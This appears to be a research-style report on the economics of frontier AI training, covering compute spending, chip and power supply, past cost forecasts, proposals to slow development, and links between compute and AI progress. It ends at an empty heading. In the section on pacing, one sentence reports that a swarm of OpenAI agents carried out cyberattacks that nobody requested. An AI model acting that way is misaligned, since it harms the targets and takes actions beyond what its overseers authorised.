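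Revenue has since moved closer to Cahn's threshold, though the threshold rises with each year's investment. An estimate cited by You and Bye has the whole generative AI market approaching $200 billion a year. Dubach finds that AI revenue covers about 15% of capital expenditure, but that comparison is too harsh because it sets one year's sales against equipment that lasts for several. If $700 billion of equipment lasts five years, it costs $140 billion a year before electricity and other running costs. Epoch AI notes that all five cloud companies are still profitable, and increasingly so. This is partly because companies spread the cost of equipment over its life in their accounts, which means that much of the recent spending has yet to reduce their profits.

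24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) objects that extrapolating past cash flow ignores the income the new data centres will bring in. Microsoft's AI business was earning at a rate of $37 billion a year, up 123%. If such growth continues, the cash shortage could come later or not at all. But sales to AI developers support this argument less than sales to other businesses do, because the developers may be paying with investors' money.

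Customers could also reduce their bills by bargaining or switching to cheaper models. So far, growth in usage has outweighed this. Anthropic gave up $600 million in lower prices and discounts, while its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Dina reports that aggressive price cuts were one reason OpenAI's revenue picked up in the third quarter. If usage stopped growing, the same cuts would quickly reduce the margins that PitchBook's valuation depends on.

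Even if demand is real, developers also risk buying too much compute, because they have to order it long before they know how much they will sell. If a company orders capacity two years ahead expecting demand to triple each year, and demand only doubles, it ends up with more than twice the capacity it needs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, as Axios reported. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026), the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, describes how small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different outcomes within a year or two.

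Financing may stop abruptly rather than tighten gradually, because the same few companies supply the chips, own shares in the developers and guarantee their debts. A default by one large developer would hurt the firms that the others rely on for credit. Forecasters who expect spending to slow smoothly as revenue growth declines should also give some weight to the possibility of several years of fast growth followed by a sudden fall.

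## The supply of chips, data centres and power

In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that it did so because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Even a company with unlimited funds has to wait for chip factories, memory makers, builders and electricity suppliers to expand. If spending grows faster than these suppliers can expand, some of it goes into higher prices instead of more compute.

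### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year (0.40 OOM) since 2024. In 2023, during the surge that followed ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

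The supply of computing power grows partly because buyers spend more and partly because chips improve. Supply has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year and performance per dollar by 49% a year, so spending on chips must have grown by a factor of roughly 1.7 a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). This is in line with the 70% yearly growth in the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure.

The world's stock of AI compute has grown a little faster than sales, and it roughly tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and owners retire few chips, the stock's growth will slow to about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year covers growth since 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023.

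The largest training runs also need many chips at one site or a few closely connected sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis holds the current record, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In June, *The record for computing capacity in a single data center* (Cottier, 2026) projected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

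At 40% utilisation, the whole of Colossus 2 could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, more than nine times the compute used to train Grok 4. That is close to the top of the range that the largest run would have reached by now on the pre-2025 trend, so there is only just enough hardware for such a run. Colossus 2 had about 560,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, and SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

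### Why expansion takes years

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, counting from the first visible land clearing or construction until the site's power capacity reaches one gigawatt. It bases this estimate on satellite images, permits and company statements. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites that Epoch AI tracks.

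These figures leave out the steps before construction, such as finding land, arranging power and getting permits. Projects that local opponents stop at that stage never enter the sample, so local opposition could reduce the supply of data centres considerably without lengthening the measured build time.

The wait also depends on how much compute a developer wants. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the delays at different levels of investment.

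| Developer's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

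Epoch AI concluded from these delays that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. Investors who want to see the returns from one expansion before paying for the next would have to wait longer each time. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the growing delays to push that back to around 2035.

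So far, spending hasn't slowed in this way. The 2025 estimate assumed that OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold a year, but the company planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. Epoch AI also now expects Hyperion about two years earlier than its previous forecast of late 2029 or 2030. Spending may have held up partly because investors, such as the lenders financing Anthropic's Google chips, haven't waited for results.

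Shortages of particular components or processes can limit chip production. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), joined by a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. AI companies can still get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. But hardly anyone else uses advanced packaging or HBM, so AI companies can get more only if suppliers build more capacity. Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

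Suppliers have reasons to be cautious about adding capacity for AI. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that factories for turbines, transformers and copper wire have to earn back their cost over decades. At normal profit margins, a supplier should build one for AI only if it expects the demand to last 10 to 30 years. Cloud companies, by contrast, can recover the cost of their chips in a few good years.

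AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that AI data centres in the US alone will use 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated the trend up to early 2025 and projected that the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and two million chips costing $200 billion.

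Developers can afford to pay much more for electricity, because energy is such a small part of a model's development cost that doubling its price would hardly change the total. Getting enough power at the right site soon enough is harder, so many companies build their own power plants. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is starting with on-site gas generation and will connect to the grid to expand. More efficient chips also help. The record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven, which implies that the largest sites get about 40% more computing capacity from each watt every year.

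### How long developers can outgrow supply

Frontier developers use only part of the world's AI compute, so for a while their compute can grow faster than the total. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates how long this can last.

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. New chips take time to install, so You estimates that 16 million were operating if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together had fewer than 4 million, or 20–30% of the operating total. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory probably used about another 15%. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, among other uses.

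More detailed estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) are similar. The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain. DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

You gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

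share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five years. These times are sensitive to the growth rates and to which developers are in the group.

| Developers | Starting share | Their yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years until they use 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 3× | 4.8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 2.5× | 2.9 |
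| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 3× | 2.5× | 7.6 |
| All five | 45% | 4× | 3× | 2.0 |

You's example may overstate how long the headroom lasts, because growth in the world's stock of compute seems to be slowing towards 2.5-fold a year. Developers will also struggle to get as much as 80% of that stock. Other companies hold much of it under long contracts, and Google and Meta need some of theirs for their advertising businesses. Buying out other users is possible but expensive. For example, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 is worth $15 billion a year.

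Once frontier developers use nearly all of the world's AI compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total. You estimates that capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, which is almost 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, quadrupling compute each year would require spending to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of today's world output. You concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

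The first year would be harder than this suggests. If the world's stock of chips triples in one year, that year's additions make up two thirds of the stock at year end. Quadrupling the stock the next year then requires adding three times the existing stock, which is 4.5 times the previous year's additions.

Compute will still grow even if spending can't rise that fast. If spending on chips stopped growing after a year in which the stock of compute tripled, and chips kept improving by 49% a year, the stock would still double in the next year and grow 1.7-fold in the year after.

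### Whether developers can extend the headroom

Faster growth in supply would delay when developers run out of headroom, and spending sped up in 2026. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The research firm TrendForce expects capital expenditure at nine American and Chinese cloud companies to rise by 106% to $957 billion in 2026, and by 60% to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If chips improve by 49% a year and take a constant share of spending, those increases would make new compute grow 3.1-fold in 2026 and 2.4-fold in 2027, which is about the recent trend.

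Some chip production has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. But this growth covers one supplier in one quarter, during a switch to more powerful chips.

Developers could also move compute from serving customers to training. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, so if it stopped serving customers entirely, its R&D compute would only double. That equals six months of growth at its recent pace of fourfold a year. Moving compute from experiments to the largest training run could have a bigger effect. Raising that run's share of R&D compute from 3% to 30% would make it ten times larger, enough for about 17 months of fivefold yearly growth.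 This fits Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that reallocation could sustain growth in training compute for another one to two years. A developer can make this shift only once, and doing so would leave less compute for the experiments that improve its methods.

Customer demand makes it costly to move compute into training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) has been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. The comparison is rough, because many of those tokens may come from small, cheap models. Supply for AI agents may also be growing faster than 3.4-fold a year, since Epoch AI later found that capacity to run them had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

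AI companies have already had to choose between their products. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant, Codex, rose to four million a week. With capacity this tight, a larger training run may mean turning away customers who would have paid to use the same chips.

### Paying more for the same run

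The cost of a training run usually tracks its size, but shortages can raise the cost without making the run larger. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first few months of 2026, by You's estimate. The cloud company Nebius then raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026). In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

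At those prices, the 10²⁶ FLOP run produces the same model but costs $190 million or $245 million, compared with about $140 million at $2 an hour.

The effect on growth rates can be just as large. Suppose a developer's training cost rises 3.5-fold in a year. If each dollar buys 49% more computation than before, its training compute grows 5.2-fold. If it instead pays 30% more to rent the same type of chip, compute grows only 2.7-fold. Both can happen in the same year, because companies that buy the newest chips benefit from better technology, while those that need extra capacity at short notice pay shortage prices, as Anthropic did with its short-term contracts in the third quarter.

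Rising rents also affect estimates of amortised cost. In a shortage, an older chip can hold or gain value, whereas Cottier and colleagues assume steady depreciation. Their method would then understate what a developer gives up by training on its own chips instead of renting them out or using them to serve customers.

Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The four largest chip designers spent about $12 billion on it in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025, though some of that increase paid for more memory rather than higher prices. At HBM's late 2025 share, a 50% rise in its price would add about 32% to component costs, which chip designers would pass on to buyers unless they accepted lower profits. To the extent that higher prices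 explain the 84% rise in the big cloud companies' spending, that spending is adding less compute than it seems to.

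## Earlier forecasts of training cost and proposals to slow down

Forecasters have published forecasts of training costs since at least 2020, and some can now be checked. Several underestimated total spending on AI. Forecasts for single training runs were more often too high, especially those from developers.

### Forecasts that growth would slow

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed that the cost of the largest training run would rise quickly to about $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP some time in the 2040s. The 2025 figure was close, as Grok 4 cost $500 million, within a factor of two. Rising from GPT-3's $2 million to $1 billion in five years requires growth of 0.54 OOM a year. The slower second phase, at about 0.15 OOM a year, has barely begun.

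CSET's 2022 report *AI and Compute* started from its own estimate that the largest training run in 2021 cost $450 million, and projected the cost forward using OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time. On that trend, the largest run would cost more than the entire US economy produces by about 2026. CSET used this to show that the trend had to break, because of cost, chip supply and the difficulty of running ever larger clusters. It was right, though growth had already slowed when the report came out. The $450 million estimate was far too high, since no known run cost that much until Grok 4 in 2025.

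In a 2023 study for Epoch AI, Ben Cottier gave several estimates of when a training run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. The last row of the table is his best guess, which also took other people's views into account.

| Forecast | Starting cost | OOM per year | Year it reaches $233 billion (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation, all systems | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.49 | 2032 (2031–2036) |
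| Extrapolation, large-scale systems | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.2 | 2047 (2035–2071) |
| Cottier's independent impression | $200 million in 2025 | 0.3 | 2036 (2032–2065) |
| Cottier's best guess | $380 million in 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 (2033–2062) |

Other people's higher estimate of the starting cost moved the forecast date more than a year earlier, but their lower estimate of the growth rate moved it about five years later.

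Cottier's best guess implies a cost of about $480 million in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 at an estimated $500 million. The faster extrapolation gives only $96 million for the same month. Cottier was right to trust judgement over the fitted line, but the close match is partly luck. At the start of 2025, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's table was Llama 3.1-405B at $50 million, which was close to the faster extrapolation's $60 million for that date and less than a seventh of Cottier's $380 million.

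The growth rate in the best guess is still untested. Starting from $380 million at the beginning of 2025, growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would bring training cost to about $920 million by December 2026. Starting from Grok 4's cost, growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year would bring it to about $2.5 billion by the same date. No publicly known run has reached either figure, which favours the slower path if the public record is complete. However, the record may well be incomplete, because the leading developers now publish so little.

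### Forecasts of steady or faster growth

In mid-2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that runs of $10 billion or $100 billion could follow between 2025 and 2027. No publicly documented run comes near $10 billion. Anthropic spent a total of $2.5 billion on compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, so it cannot have paid for a $10 billion run in either year. But Amodei was talking about the whole industry, and may have meant a wider measure of cost, such as the price of the cluster. Developers also have a reason to talk about very large future runs while they are raising money for them.

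Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years, from about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 10 million in 2028 and 100 million in 2030. The 2030 cluster, he estimated, would cost more than $1 trillion.

A four-month training run that occupied all of Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would cost around $110 billion, because under the depreciation that Cottier and colleagues assume, it would use up about 11% of the value of the new hardware. To reach that figure from Grok 4 by mid-2030, training costs would have to grow by a factor of 2.9 a year. That is about the rate from 2020 to 2025, so Aschenbrenner's forecast is close to a plain extrapolation of training costs.

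Aschenbrenner's forecast for data centres has held up well so far. Colossus 2 already has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Reaching 10 million in 2028 looks harder, since Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million in January of that year, and it or another site would need nearly three times that by the end of the year. Aschenbrenner also expected worldwide AI investment to reach about $500 billion a year in 2026, and Josh You estimates that it is approaching twice that.

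Deutsche Bank was also too cautious about total spending. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the bank expected the largest cloud companies to spend a cumulative $4 trillion on AI data centres through 2030. Less than a year later, analysts' forecasts of capital expenditure added up to about $5.2 trillion for 2026 to 2030 alone, although not all of that is for AI.

| Forecast | What it measures | Predicted | Known by December 2026 |
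|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest run, 2025 | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Cottier, 2023, extrapolation at 0.49 OOM | Largest run, July 2025 | $96 million | $500 million |
| Cottier, 2023, best guess | Largest run, July 2025 | $480 million | $500 million |
| Amodei, 2024 | Largest run, 2025–2027 | $10 billion to $100 billion | $500 million |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Largest cluster, 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 million |
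| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Worldwide AI investment, 2026 | $500 billion | Nearly $1 trillion |

Someone who knew in 2024 how much companies would invest in AI by 2026 would probably have expected a training run much more expensive than any now on record. Developers seem to have used the extra compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers instead.

### Newer estimates for 2030

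In October 2026, Deutsche Bank estimated the cost of training artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work. According to 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), a Chinese news report, the bank assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP. Finishing in four months with Nvidia's current Vera Rubin chips would require 7.8 million chips, 26 gigawatts of power and about $900 billion of hardware. A single training run would cost about 11% of the hardware price, or about $96 billion. If chips keep getting cheaper, the bank expects the hardware to cost $200 billion by 2030 and a single run about $20 billion.

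The fall from $900 billion to $200 billion fits the recent trend in price-performance, but the starting point looks optimistic. Each chip would need to perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second throughout the run. That is 30 times what an H100 achieves at 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, and a Rubin chip could reach that rate only by using lower-precision numbers. Grok 4's training run got about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, and the bank's 2030 run would get 50 times as many. If FLOP per dollar improved by only 49% a year from Grok 4 onwards, the bank's run would cost about $137 billion in mid-2030.

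The bank's note also discusses when superintelligence might arrive, but it doesn't derive the date from this calculation. According to 张's *生存还是毁灭*, the date comes from what Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, calls the "San Francisco consensus", the belief in Silicon Valley that larger models and self-improving AI will lead to superintelligence around 2030. The calculation does suggest that cost need not rule out an AGI-level model by then. Training costs would have to grow only 2.1-fold a year to rise from $500 million to $20 billion in five years, and about threefold a year to reach $137 billion.

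*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on LessWrong, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without more money, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, at 0.17 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.70. Scaling that now takes six years would then take about 25, and by the post's estimate, repeating this decade's growth would take until around 2050. Revenue has risen sharply since 2025, which makes an early end to funding less likely, but it is still far from ruled out.

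Cottier's threshold of 1% of US GDP is now about $320 billion, which is 2.8 orders of magnitude above the cost of Grok 4. This uses a GDP of nearly $32 trillion a year in early 2026, according to a news story quoted in the blog post *Portents Of Doom* (2026).

| OOM per year | Year reached, if growth continued straight after Grok 4 | Year reached, if Grok 4 still holds the record in December 2026 |
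|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2039 | 2040 |
| 0.38 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 0.49 | 2031 | 2032 |
| 0.54 | 2030 | 2032 |

The hardware required makes the earlier dates harder to believe. A four-month run costing $320 billion would need a cluster worth about $3 trillion, which is nearly three years of capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies at the level analysts forecast for 2027. A limit of 1% of GDP on training cost therefore allows a hardware investment far larger than 1% of GDP, and financing or chip supply would probably stop the growth in training cost before it reached that limit.

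### Calls to pace the frontier

All these forecasts assume that developers will train larger models when they can afford to. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they should instead slow the rate at which models become more capable. Amodei's reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of some other large AI companies supported the call.

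Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't limit spending. The second step could limit it, but Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The essay also says that pacing doesn't mean halting training. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If the cost of the largest run would otherwise triple each year, delaying each new size of run by one year would cut the cost of the largest run at any given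 date to a third, and a two-year delay would cut it to a ninth.

Some supporters of pacing want less than a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. On this reading, threefold growth in training costs could continue, and pacing would apply only to a sudden acceleration beyond that rate.

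Anthropic's contracts are also evidence of what it expects. It has committed to spending $895.4 billion, which suggests that a slowdown would change how it uses its chips much sooner than it would change how much it spends.

### What a quota on research compute would do

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, explains how a government could enforce a slowdown. The proposal followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. The simplest option is a temporary pause, enforced by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Companies would stop spending on training but could continue spending on compute.

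A more lasting option is to set quotas, which might require a company to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for everything that makes models more capable, including training, experiments and AI agents doing research. The publication requirement is meant to stop companies from disguising other research as safety work, since a company that did so would pay for the compute and then have to share the results with its competitors.

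Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so a 5% quota for R&D would allow about $2 billion a year. More than half of its compute spending goes to R&D, and the quota would cut that at least tenfold. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $140 million to $245 million, so Anthropic could still train several models of that size each year. It could also afford a run the size of Grok 4's, which might cost $1 billion at rental prices. The quota would mostly reduce the compute used for experiments and AI research agents, and the cost of the largest run might not fall at all.

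A fixed percentage also lowers research spending without permanently lowering its growth rate. If total compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, the 5% would equal the original 50% in absolute terms after about 20 months. But that growth would depend on customers. A company that now uses a third of its compute to serve them would first have to roughly double its sales of computation to fill the 70%, probably by cutting prices. After that, it could expand research only as fast as it expanded sales.

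AI Futures Project points out that a company could get round the rules by, for example, generating training data before a pause begins, or having an outside firm buy access to its models, produce data with them and sell it back. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. AI Futures Project's main reservation about quotas is that most of the delay would come while AI is still fairly weak, when extra time is less valuable.

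Two other options don't limit spending directly. One would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training, which would make research compute less productive. The other would set a maximum level of risk, judged by outside assessors. This could raise training costs, because AI Futures Project expects it to encourage companies to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that are ten times less efficient.

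### Limits based on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed shared limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published. Such a limit would apply to the result of pretraining rather than the money or compute used, so its effect on spending would change as technology improves.

Suppose developers agreed not to go below a certain loss. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach it by a factor of three each year, and a dollar bought 49% more computation each year, then:

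cost of reaching the limit after *t* years = cost today ÷ (3 × 1.49)^*t*

A pre-training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $31 million after one year and $7 million after two. Developers could agree to lower the limit gradually instead. If each year's limit allowed ten times as much effective compute as the last, the cost of pre-training would still grow 2.2-fold a year.

Developers could also spend more on training without breaking the limit, because a smaller model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one. The smaller model takes more compute to train but is cheaper to serve, which makes it attractive to a company with many customers. The limit would also need an agreed set of test texts, since losses measured on different texts aren't comparable. Even then, a model could improve at programming while its loss on those texts stayed the same.

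The largest loophole in a limit on pre-training is the training that comes after pre-training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws on frontier AI are mostly based on the assumption that progress comes from larger pre-training runs, while companies were already turning to reasoning at the time of use. If only pre-training were limited, a developer could spend the money it saved on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and longer reasoning.

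If pre-training loss were limited, how much money developers moved to reinforcement learning would depend on whether it can substitute for pre-training or relies on it. *Slowdown After 2028* mentions signs that current reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the pre-trained model already has. If so, the limit would also reduce what developers gain from reinforcement learning, giving them less reason to spend the savings there. If reinforcement learning can create broad new abilities by itself, total training costs could keep growing about as fast as before.

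## Whether AI progress depends on rising spending

If training costs stopped rising, better methods could still make models more capable. How much they would help depends on whether developers can find new ones without using more and more compute for experiments. If so, a slowdown in spending would delay transformative AI only modestly, but otherwise the delay could be many years.

### Why progress could be proportional to compute

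In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that new methods do need more compute, and estimate how slower compute growth would then affect AI progress. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of the software tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. An agent with a one-hour time horizon at 50% reliability succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months.

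The argument has four steps:

1. Time horizon depends on effective compute, in which *A* is the multiplier from better algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β, where *E* is the compute used for experiments, λ is the payoff from more of it, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
3. If *E* stayed fixed, *A* would keep rising, but more and more slowly. *A* can grow at a constant rate only if *E*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β, so in the long run *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E* on a log scale.
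4. If developers always divide R&D compute between experiments and training in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total.

Together these give:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Time horizon and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of R&D compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon.

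Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, time horizon doubles every 6.8 months if R&D compute grows fourfold a year, which is close to the observed pace. If R&D compute only doubles each year, time horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. As a result, agents in the forecast reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

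The delay is longer at 80% reliability because agents reach any given time horizon later, so more of the progress toward it happens after growth slows. If growth drops to a third of its old rate, a milestone that would have come one year after the slowdown began arrives two years late, and one that would have come three years after it began arrives six years late.

Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. The size of the delay, though not the proportionality, depends on OpenAI's projection, which is now more than a year old.

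### Testing the assumptions

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between training compute and time horizon on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. After adjusting for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope on a log scale explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after also correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute.

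The fit flattened slightly for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for these diminishing returns, their estimate of how long a slowdown in compute would delay a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

This test covers only the first step of the argument. It holds methods fixed, so it can't show whether finding better methods takes more compute. The historical record can't settle the question either, because two quantities that both grow exponentially will look proportional whether or not one causes the other.

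The assumption about experiments also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra compute. In the basic model, compute is the only input to research, so neither human nor AI researchers can speed up progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and call the assumption contestable.

They also tried a version with research labour as a second input. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference seems small because the calculation includes only human labour. With the same parameters, if the growth of R&D compute dropped from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow 6.7-fold a year to keep time horizon growing at its old pace. No company can hire that fast, but AI that does research might supply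 that much labour, at least for a while.

### How quickly methods have improved

Direct measurements of algorithmic progress show that it is fast. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (model's capability – benchmark's difficulty))

The function σ keeps the score between 0% and 100%, and α reflects how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks varies. Using this measure of capability, they estimated that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level falls about sixfold a year.

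Whitfill and colleagues estimated from time horizons that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval: 1.9-fold to 37-fold). At that rate, better algorithms and rising training costs contribute equally to the growth in effective compute, whereas at sixfold a year, better algorithms supply about half of the growth and rising training costs a little over a third. The sixfold estimate fits better with the view of Anthropic's Jared Kaplan that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains.

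Capabilities have also been improving faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues, rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. Scores from before 2023 are quite uncertain. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which fits poorly with the constant growth that Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

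When AI progress accelerated, training costs kept growing at the same rate of about threefold a year. The acceleration coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. But developers began using much more compute to run models at about the same time, and Epoch AI notes that this makes the causes hard to separate.

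None of these rates shows what would happen if spending stopped growing. Developers found the methods behind the sixfold yearly gain while their budgets for experiments were rising several-fold a year.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

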